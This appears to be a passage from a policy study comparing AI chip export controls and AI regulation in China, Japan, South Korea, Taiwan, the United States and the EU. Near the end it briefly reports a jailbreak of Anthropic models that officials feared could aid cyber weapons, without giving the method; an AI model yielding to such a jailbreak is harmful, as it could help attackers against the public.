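The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei. The American think tank argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. Epoch AI's figures don't support that, since a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. The council's warning about exports is easier to defend. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and they would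 indeed equal more than three years of Huawei's present output.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, puts this foreign capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than Huawei will produce that year. It also gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but that dates from October, before the American rule on rented chips, so the actual figure may be much lower.

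### What DeepSeek does with Huawei's chips

In December 2026, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. The company said the system was already handling substantial traffic. In a two-hour sample, it generated about 138 tokens per second per request, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek chose the sample, and the system could reuse stored results for most of the input, so responses might be slower for a customer submitting documents the system hasn't processed before. The code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

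Running a model is easier on Chinese chips than training one. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. The delivery company Meituan has since claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

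Analysts disagree about Huawei's software, which determines how much of a chip's speed a developer can use. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and predicts that DeepSeek will rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI considers the software far less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek's engineers write much of their own low-level code, so their success doesn't mean an ordinary company could switch as easily.

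### Who may import an Nvidia chip?

H200 chips now need permission from both the US and Chinese governments to reach data centres in China. The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May 2026, but China has let in only a small number.

Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips before the H200 became available. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. By September the government was advising companies to avoid both the H20 and another chip made for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia had licences to sell the H20 but had shipped none, which it blamed on the government's guidance, according to GuruFocus' *China's AI Gambit*. The Financial Times reported in October that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips. In January 2026, the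 week the United States eased its review of H200 exports, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told agents not to let the chip in.

The government relaxed this position in July. It told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply for H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The government might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips without giving up on self-sufficiency.

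In mid-July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The American licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000, but the Chinese government requires most of the chips to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

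By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Measured by total processing performance (TPP), they equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. In mainland China, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The Chinese government's own import policy therefore causes part of the current shortage.

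The government's apparent reason is that easy access to Nvidia chips would weaken demand for Chinese ones. It wants companies to run models on Chinese chips and keep imported H200s for training. Companies still buy from Nvidia when they can. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that meets the American limits. That is twice the number of AI chips Huawei will make this year.

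### Domestic chips and state money

Data centres with state funding face a stricter rule. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new projects with any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. Chinese chips can still contain foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

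China also uses subsidies to promote domestic chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. The cuts matter because these chips use more electricity for the same work. A national investment fund set up in 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), supports the chipmakers.

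Since 2022 the state's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme has also directed data centres towards inland regions with plentiful energy. In June 2026 the government was drafting a five-year plan to spend about $295 billion on a national network of AI data centres, with 80% Chinese technology (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost of that data centre at $6.4 billion, so the money would pay for about 46 like it, with a total of 3.7 million H100-equivalents. That is less than a sixth of what Nvidia will produce in 2026 alone. Better chips would raise the total, but Huawei and its suppliers would first have to make enough of them.

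None of these measures regulates what a company trains. A state-funded data centre in Guizhou, for example, has to show whose chips it uses, but it can use them to run a shopping app or to train a model with 10^26 operations. The application to import H200s comes closer to oversight because the company must explain its purpose for importing them. Officials could use the answers to find out which developers are building large clusters, though there is no sign that they check the resulting models for danger.

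Chinese authorities issue most of these rules to companies as unpublished guidance, with no stated penalty or right of appeal. The rules have still kept hundreds of thousands of chips out of the mainland, which makes them more effective so far than many published rules on AI.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China's outward controls rely on its large share of the world's supply of some raw materials. China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium and more than half of the world's germanium, and it refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Gallium is used in radar, power electronics and the lasers in optical links, and germanium is used in optical fibre and infrared cameras. Rare earths are used mainly in strong magnets, but they are also used in chipmaking tools, in precise motors and in coatings that protect etching chambers.

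| Start or announcement | Items | Scope | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2023 | Gallium and germanium | Licence for every destination | In force |
| 3 December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | General ban on exports to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| 3 December 2024 | All dual-use items | Ban on exports to US military users or for military purposes | In force |
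| 4 April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and some magnets | Licence for every destination | In force |
| 9 October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing equipment and technology, some battery materials and industrial diamonds, and some foreign-made goods | Licence, in some cases for sales between other countries | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The timing of China's restrictions suggests retaliation. The Ministry of Commerce announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium three days after the Dutch government published its first rule on immersion lithography machines. It banned sales of both metals to the United States a day after BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the American controls. It restricted exports of the seven rare earths two days after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world.

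The October 2025 rules went furthest, because they applied to goods made outside China. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain goods, mainly magnets and materials for coating chips, if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. For example, a Japanese factory selling a $100 magnet to an American customer would have needed a licence if the magnet contained ten cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The comparable American threshold is usually 25%. Goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology would also have needed a licence, even if they contained no Chinese material.

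The October rules also singled out advanced chips. The ministry would decide case by case on rare earths for these uses:

- Logic chips made with 14-nanometre or more advanced processes.
- Memory chips with 256 or more layers.
- The machines and materials used to make or test such chips.
- AI research with potential military uses.

This would have given Chinese officials a say over supplies for TSMC, Samsung and ASML. But the parts that applied to foreign-made goods have never taken effect. They were due to start on 1 December 2025, and China suspended them on 7 November, a week after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea.

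The suspension was for one year, but on 9 November 2026, a day before it was due to end, the ministry extended it by two months (Global Rift, 2026, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*). The two governments were formalising an extension of their trade truce ahead of another expected meeting between the presidents (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). On 24 November, a week after that meeting, the ministry also extended the separate suspension on gallium, germanium and antimony (The News International, 2026, *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war*). If the talks fail, both sets of rules return in January unless the government acts again.

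### What the controls did to supply

China exported no gallium or germanium in August 2023, the first month of licensing, according to its customs data. Shipments resumed as the ministry granted licences. Reuters found in July 2025 that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico had jumped after the ban on sales to the United States, and that Chinese companies appeared to be sending the material through those countries despite the ban.

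The April 2025 licence requirements had a larger effect, although they did not ban any exports. Exporters had to wait for approval, and in May China's exports of rare-earth magnets were 74% lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week, and Suzuki paused production of its Swift car in Japan. Exports recovered over the summer after talks between the two governments.

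China's controls on metal exports mostly hurt carmakers. AI chips are mainly silicon and contain very little of the controlled metals, so the controls don't directly limit computing power. They could slow chip factories if toolmakers ran out of parts, but toolmakers need only small quantities and can stockpile them. Other countries can also build refineries, which is easier than building a rival to ASML. The Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium oxide in Malaysia in May 2025, but China's hold on heavy rare earths will still last for years.

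### Know-how and Nexperia

China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 the government added technology for personalised recommendations, while the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok. This gave Beijing a say over whether ByteDance could hand TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer. In December 2023 China banned exports of technology for making rare-earth magnets, which makes it harder for other countries to replace Chinese supplies. In July 2025 it added some methods for making battery materials to the catalogue.

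The catalogue has not stopped DeepSeek and other developers from publishing their models' parameters for anyone to download. TechNode also reports that Huawei's cloud business has begun offering computing on Ascend 950 chips abroad. China is therefore restricting inputs and some know-how while trying to win foreign users for its models and chips.

The dispute over Nexperia showed that China can also withhold finished chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple components for cars and electronics. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, which covered Nexperia because Wingtech was on the list. The next day, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia because it feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology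 and production out of Europe.

On 4 October the Chinese government banned Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting certain products. The company makes many of its wafers in Europe but packages most of its chips in Dongguan, in southern China, so carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico. The Chinese government began allowing exemptions in November, after the Trump–Xi meeting, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. But the conflict inside the company continued. The European side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and in February 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered an investigation and kept the chief executive suspended.

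These components cost a few cents and are not used to train AI models. China could use them as a chokepoint because carmakers cannot quickly approve a replacement. But the Dutch government acted first, so the case is better evidence of how China retaliates than of a plan to deny chips to foreigners.

### A mirror of the American controls?

China's Ministry of Commerce says that its controls protect national security and prevent the spread of weapons. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the ministry, told the state newspaper Global Times that they help prevent greater global instability. He described November's extension as a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called the October 2025 rules a "global supply chain power grab".

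China's security grounds are plausible for some items. Missiles and fighter aircraft contain rare-earth magnets, and China has kept its ban on exports to the American military in force throughout the truce. Security doesn't easily explain the other restrictions. China banned gallium sales to American civilian buyers in December 2024 and suspended that ban around the time of a summit, though any danger from those sales would have remained.

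The legal design of China's export controls closely follows the American one, and now includes a control list, case-by-case licences and rules for foreign-made goods. The limits for advanced chips in China's October rules resemble those in the 2022 American rules on supplies to Chinese chip factories. The American limits began at 14 or 16 nanometres for logic chips and 128 layers for flash memory. Chinese officials could point out that they had only copied a practice the United States already considered legitimate.

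China and the United States have both used security controls as bargaining tools, so they differ less in this respect than critics suggest. The United States allowed H200 sales after trade negotiations with China, and it collects a duty on them.

American and Chinese controls differ more in purpose. The United States has tried since 2022 to keep China behind in one capability, and it has continued to require licences for the best chips through every truce. China's strictest rules seem designed to make the other side withdraw its measures. China suspended them when it obtained concessions, and no Chinese rule is meant to limit how much computing power an American company can have. The licence requirements that remain in force give China lasting influence over foreign manufacturers, so its outward measures are more than threats, but they only partly resemble chip denial.

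### Has scarcity made the government easier on developers?

A government that fears falling behind might avoid burdening its own companies, and China's rules on generative AI offer some support for this. In April 2023, six months after the first American chip rule, the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that covered research, required generated content to be true and accurate, and set fines. The final version in July exempted research that the public could not use, asked for "effective measures" to improve accuracy, and dropped the specific fines.

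It is conjecture that the chip shortage led officials to soften the draft, and they do not appear to have cited it at the time. The government had other reasons to help its developers, since ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and China's economy was weak after the pandemic.

Later events don't settle whether chip scarcity made China's rules more lenient. If it did, the rules should have become stricter when chips became easier to obtain. China did introduce new requirements for ethics committees and a campaign against unfiled services after the United States decided to allow H200 sales. But the Chinese government was blocking those chips at the time, so its developers gained hardly any. In November 2026, Chinese officials were preparing a comprehensive AI law and new safety standards while the United States was tightening its controls again, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

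There is better evidence that scarcity has added to developers' burdens. They must still file their public chatbots, and must now also justify buying foreign chips and adapt their software to Chinese ones. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) quotes industry insiders who expect November's US rule to disrupt chip supplies in the short term, depending on how strictly the United States enforces it and how much Chinese factories can produce.

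## Do Japan, South Korea and Taiwan show the same pattern?

Japan and Taiwan come close to the American pattern. Both require licenses to export chip technology, and neither can fine a company under an AI law for how it trains a model. South Korea has binding rules on both chip exports and domestic AI, and its AI rules include a training-compute threshold, but the government has put off fines under them until at least January 2027. Chipmakers elsewhere depend on Japanese machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese factories.

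### What Japan's AI law asks of companies

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes it as a "fundamental law", which sets principles and directs government policy without detailed rules for companies. The Act has no compute threshold, and a developer in Japan can train a model with 10^26 operations without reporting it.

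According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the act obliges companies only to cooperate with government policy, for example by following guidelines and taking part in surveys. The act sets no penalties. If a company does not cooperate, the government can give it guidance and advice and may publish its name, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. British MPs have asked for a similar sanction.

The Japanese government has put informal pressure on an AI company. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the government had asked X to improve its safeguards after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Grok was already on the market, so the case is weak evidence of how officials would treat a dangerous model before release.

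### Japanese machines and chips

Japan's export controls are much stricter, and exporters who break them can go to prison. In July 2023 the government began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI, 2023) lists 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The rule also covers the know-how for designing and making the machines. It covers more stages of production than the first Dutch rule, which took effect that September and mainly affected ASML's immersion machines.

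Exporters need a licence for every destination, but Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* describes a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, which include the United States, South Korea and Taiwan but not China.

According to the Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2023), this rule followed a US request that Japan and the Netherlands match the American restrictions of October 2022, and both countries tightened their rules. METI cited the risk of military use and the need to supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement, and said it had also considered other countries' latest controls on chipmaking equipment. Its explanation names neither the United States nor China. *Japan's Latest Export Regulations on Semiconductors* points out that Japan had previously adopted only controls from multilateral lists. Japan therefore departed from that practice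 two years before the EU did.

The controls did not end Japanese sales to China. In April–June 2024, China accounted for almost half the revenue of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker. As with ASML, the revenue figure does not show whether these sales included the most advanced tools.

A second round of controls took effect on 28 May 2025, the day parliament passed the AI law. Several of the new items in the list from METI (2025) would help a factory make advanced chips without an extreme ultraviolet machine:

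- Software for designing chips that a factory prints with repeated exposures, the method SMIC used for Huawei's phone chip.
- Nanoimprint machines, which stamp a pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it with light.
- Add-on equipment that, among other conditions, improves an immersion machine's overlay to 2.4 nanometres or less, the limit in the Dutch rule of 2024.

The add-on entry matters because Chinese factories already own many immersion machines. Without it, a Japanese supplier might have upgraded an older machine to match machines that ASML could not sell without a licence.

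The same round added AI chips and the computers that contain them. A chip needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 6,000 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The United States had dropped its own data-transfer condition eighteen months earlier. Japan kept the condition until 14 February 2026, according to METI, so Nvidia's H800 needed no Japanese licence before then.

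### South Korea's threshold of 10^26

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the act as having three parts: transparency duties for generative and "high-impact" AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader rules on governance. The act applies to foreign companies, and large ones must appoint a representative in South Korea.

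South Korea's safety requirements start at 10^26 training operations, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. This threshold is the same as California's and ten times the EU's. Developers of models above it must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less compute than this, so they would fall outside the South Korean requirements.

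The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), or roughly a thousandth of the €15 million that the European Commission can impose on even a small provider. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a representative, refusing an inspection and disobeying a corrective order among the grounds for a fine. If a developer skips its risk assessment, the ministry must therefore first order it to comply, and can fine it only if it ignores the order.

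The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year. AlgeriaTech says this delays only fines, and officials can still demand data, inspect companies and suspend a dangerous service. But according to Chambers' *Recent regulatory trends in AI industry*, the ministry is likely to investigate or fine companies only in exceptional circumstances. The ministry therefore keeps its legal powers but plans to use them rarely. According to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, the ministry's own documents describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

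The EU also had a year without fines, then sent formal requests for information within weeks of its end. South Korea could do the same from 22 January 2027.

### South Korean chip licences

The penalties for illegal exports are far heavier. Anyone who ships a listed item without a licence risks up to five years in prison or a fine of up to three times its value, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025). If the export was meant to help spread weapons, the maximum rises to seven years or five times the value. A company that illegally exported a $300,000 AI server could be fined $900,000, about 45 times the highest fine under the AI Basic Act.

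South Korea's entry for AI chips originally had the same two conditions as Japan's. In July 2026 the trade ministry proposed removing the data-transfer condition and adding more chipmaking equipment to the controls, including several deposition machines and the protective films for extreme ultraviolet masks. It planned for the changes to take effect on 1 September, according to BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026). The new codes, 3A501.a.16 for chips and 4A507 for computers, are the ones the EU and the UK use.

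| Government | AI chip control began | TPP limit | Condition on data transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2022 | 4,800 | Dropped in November 2023 |
| United Kingdom | April 2024 | 6,000 | Dropped in 2025 |
| Japan | May 2025 | 6,000 | Dropped in February 2026 |
| EU | November 2025 | 6,000 | Never included |
| South Korea | By July 2026 | 6,000 | Removal proposed in July 2026 |

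The drafters in Europe and Japan evidently started from American text, raised the limit and failed to update a number. METI's explanation of the 2026 entry correctly gives 375 trillion 16-bit operations per second as an example that meets the limit of 6,000, but then restates that speed as 2 × 150 trillion, which is only 300 trillion. At 16 bits, 300 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 4,800, the American limit, and BIS uses the same example correctly in its own rule. The EU's mistaken example also gives 300 trillion. These errors don't prove that the United States asked for the chip entries, but they show how closely other governments followed its method.

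South Korea had a commercial reason to adopt similar controls. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that American officials were urging it to restrict exports of chip technology to China. That September the United States exempted countries with equivalent controls from some new licence requirements on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking, but left South Korea out, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Quantum Computing and Next-Generation Semiconductor Export Controls*. Three months later the trade ministry announced controls on 21 advanced items, noting that many countries already had similar ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers*. The controls took effect in February 2025.

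South Korea has also had the legal power to impose controls independently of any international group since July 2024. Chambers found that it had not used this power by August 2025.

South Korean customs officers are enforcing the export rules more actively. They detected illegal exports of strategic items worth 243 billion won, about $165 million, in the first five months of 2026, according to Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026). The total covers every kind of strategic item, so chips may account for only a small share. Courts are more lenient than the maximum penalties suggest. Yulchon's *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026) finds that judges often impose fines or suspended sentences even in large cases.

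### Who controls South Korean memory?

South Korea's strongest chokepoint is high-bandwidth memory, but the United States imposed the main restriction on selling it to China. The American rule of December 2024 covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included all the high-bandwidth memory then in production, Asia Business Daily reported. The rule applies to Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule. The South Korean government responded that companies could limit the damage by switching to forms of export that the American rules allowed. BKL's summary of the 2026 proposal mentions no new control on memory.

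The two companies are also vulnerable because their factories in China make an estimated 30–40% of their worldwide memory output (Koh, 2026, *Annual Consultation Report Korea 2025*). They used to have standing American permission to equip those factories. In August 2025 the United States announced that it would end this permission and require permits for American equipment from January 2026. Reuters reported in December that the United States had instead granted them annual licences for 2026. The United States can therefore decide each year whether the factories keep receiving American machines.

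South Korea controls the know-how behind its memory industry. Companies must obtain approval or file a report before transferring protected technologies abroad, according to Shin & Kim. These rules protect South Korea's industrial lead against all foreign competitors, including American ones.

### Taiwan's law without duties

Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. The law has only 20 clauses. According to Li and Hsiung in *AI Watch*, it sets principles for the government to follow when promoting AI, such as safety, privacy and transparency, but places no obligations on private companies.

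Sector regulators could impose duties later. Morrison Foerster notes that the digital ministry has issued a framework for classifying AI risks, which these regulators can use when writing their own rules. As in the UK, this approach leaves a gap for general-purpose models.

### Taiwan lists Huawei and SMIC

Taiwanese exporters need a permit for "strategic high-tech commodities", a category that includes advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Taiwan cannot join the Wassenaar Arrangement because of its diplomatic status, so it takes most of its technical descriptions of these goods from the EU's dual-use list.

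Taiwan also keeps a list of risky buyers. On 10 June 2025 it added 601 names, including Huawei, SMIC and some of their subsidiaries. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to send them controlled items, according to MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025). The update brought the list to 10,844 names. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025) reports that the government mainly consulted the lists of the United Nations and friendly countries.

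The United States had blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of the US foreign direct product rule, almost five years before Taiwan's own listing. No public American request preceded that listing, but Taiwan was adopting a judgement the United States had made years earlier.

The listing still lets Taiwan's government refuse a permit if the United States relaxes its rules, and stop a Taiwanese supplier from selling a product that contains no American technology. The listing is less useful against disguised buyers, because it doesn't cover intermediaries that aren't named on it. TSMC dies were found in Huawei's 910C chip although TSMC had stopped selling to Huawei.

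Taiwan has also tried to use chip exports as leverage in a dispute unrelated to American policy. In September 2025 it announced that companies would need approval to send 47 kinds of chips and related goods to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office. It suspended the plan within days. The move was closer to China's use of metal exports as a bargaining tool than to the American attempt to limit a rival's computing power.

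### Which governments fit?

| Government | Duties on AI developers | Outward controls | American influence | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Cooperation, without penalties | Licences for machines and AI chips | Direct request for the 2023 machine rule | Fits |
| South Korea | Binding above 10^26 operations, with small fines deferred | Licences for machines and AI chips | Pressure and an exemption to gain; American rule on memory | Both sides |
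| Taiwan | None in the AI law | Permits for listed goods and extra checks on listed buyers | Followed American blacklists years later | Fits |

Japan and Taiwan fit the legal pattern more clearly than the United States does, because they have no equivalent of California's law or the White House reviews.

South Korea is harder to classify. Few models reach its threshold and its fines are deferred, so its developers may notice little difference from Japan. But the South Korean ministry can order a company to comply, while Japanese officials can only advise. South Korea is therefore closer to the EU, with binding rules on both domestic compute and chip exports, although its domestic rules are much weaker.

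None of the three reverses the American pattern overall. South Korea comes closest in memory chips, because it has its own domestic AI law while the United States imposes the main limit on its memory chip sales to China.

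## What explains the differences?

Japan and Taiwan require licenses to export chip technology but place few binding rules on AI developers, while the EU and South Korea have binding rules for both exports and developers. China screens public chatbots closely but leaves model training mostly unregulated. Five explanations could account for these differences, and each leads to a prediction that can be tested against these cases.

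| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply position | Governments restrict goods that their own companies dominate | Controls on goods a country barely makes |
| Legal powers | Officials change export lists quickly, while duties on developers wait for new laws | A new AI law that contains no real duties |
| Reliance on American law | Allies add few chip controls of their own | Allied controls on chips that American law already covers |
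| Different aims | Each rule's triggers and exemptions match one danger | One legal tool that serves both purposes |
| Cost to outsiders | Governments burden foreign companies more than their own | Strict rules that mainly burden domestic companies |

### Do governments restrict what they control?

Export controls follow the supply chain fairly closely. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) lists controls that three governments had adopted without international agreement. The United States restricted advanced chips and chipmaking machines, Japan restricted chipmaking equipment, and China restricted gallium, germanium, graphite and advanced drones. Each government chose goods in which its own companies were strong.

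Enforcement gives governments a reason to control hardware rather than software. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. Officials can trace a chip or a machine by its serial number, but they cannot trace software this way.

The EU and the UK are hard to explain because they restrict exports of AI chips that they barely make. South Korea leads the world in high-bandwidth memory, but the United States imposed the main limit on selling it to China. Taiwan makes nearly all of the newest chips but blacklisted Huawei six years after the United States did.

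European governments also hesitate to use the leverage they have. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, Calcara and Meyers (2026) report that the Biden administration pressed these governments to control parts and materials for ASML's machines, which would have affected the German companies Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF. Calcara and Meyers conclude that Europe struggles to use its leverage collectively.

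Supply position explains the timing of controls even less well. American companies led chip design long before October 2022, and ASML already had no rival in extreme ultraviolet machines when the Dutch government licensed the export of one to China in 2018. A strong supplier makes a control effective, but a government needs some other reason to adopt it.

### Is a list easier to change than a law?

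British ministers amended their export list within weeks in 2025, but the bill they had promised on AI developers never appeared. Legal powers could explain this difference, but so could ministers caring more about exports. A stronger test would be a case where officials are worried about a domestic model but have no safety law that lets them act. If legal powers matter, we would expect those officials to use export law.

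On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

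The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

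The department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company privately, by letter, that an activity needs a licence. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that, without broader safety rules, the department may have no alternative to private, one-off orders.

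Export law was poorly suited to the purpose. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many of its members doubted it too.

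The episode is good evidence that legal powers shape policy, because officials are unlikely to have chosen such an awkward tool if they had a better one. But the administration had preferred voluntary reviews to a safety statute, so the lack of powers was partly its own choice. Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set standards and a procedure if the government wants to switch models on and off.

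Domestic rules don't lag behind export controls in China, where officials can issue both without a new statute. Calcara and Doppen (2026) note that China's Export Control Law of 2020 gives the government broad authority over exports. The internet regulator has similar freedom over domestic rules, and it moved from draft to final rules on generative AI in three months.

A slow legislative process can't be the reason AI developers in Japan and Taiwan have so few duties, because both legislatures passed AI laws and chose light rules. Japan's parliament passed its law on the same day that the country's controls on AI chips took effect, and the law has no penalties. Taiwan's law places no duties on companies.

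### Why did the EU regulate models before chips?

The EU passed the AI Act more than a year before its common control on AI chips, the opposite order to the United States and the UK. This is partly because the EU's treaties limit the subjects on which it can legislate.

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national laws so that products and services can move freely between member states. The AI Act rests mainly on this internal-market power. No single government can veto such a law, because the Council can adopt it with the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population.

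Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Stanford Law School's *The EU Space Act* (2026) describes the resulting conflict in a proposed space law, which relies on the EU's power to regulate the internal market but lets governments invoke national security without clear limits. The AI Act's exemption for purely military systems follows the same division between EU market regulation and national responsibility for security.

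In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in the Werner and Leifer cases, that export controls on dual-use goods belong to trade policy even when their purpose is security. Trade policy is an exclusive EU power, so the treaties appear to let the EU pass a law allowing the Commission to add chips to the control list on its own initiative.

CSIS's *The European Union’s Economic Security Strategy Update* reads the division more narrowly. It treats economic security as part of national security and expects little EU legislation on it beyond foreign investment screening. *A constitutional perspective on EU arms controls* argues, by contrast, that even controls on arms sales outside the EU belong partly to trade policy. The 1995 rulings make the broader reading more convincing for chips, though they do not settle who should judge the risk of a particular sale.

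The more immediate obstacle was therefore the Dual-Use Regulation, which gave the Commission almost no way to control items other than surveillance tools unless an international group had already agreed to control them. Bora and Rueda (2025) trace the dispute over whether export control is a matter of trade or security to 1992, when member states began two years of talks that failed to settle it. Member states later blocked several of the Commission's proposals for the 2021 regulation.

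Speaking about arms, the French and German defence ministers said that "the Commission has no role to play" in export controls. The remark is weaker evidence about chips. A practical drawback of national licensing is that companies reroute exports through less restrictive member states, which a Commission survey confirmed, according to Calcara and Doppen.

These legal limits explain why the EU acted late but not why most member states did so little on their own. Any of them could have put AI chips on a national list, as the Dutch government did with lithography machines. *The power of control*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations in 2023, urged the EU to set its own limits on technology for China, which suggests the EU lacked a policy as well as a procedure. Once all 27 governments agreed in May 2025, they had a common chip control within six months.

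### Do allies leave the work to American law?

The UK, Japan, South Korea and the EU have each adopted a control on advanced AI chips, even though American law covers almost every such chip. This counts against the idea that allies simply rely on the United States.

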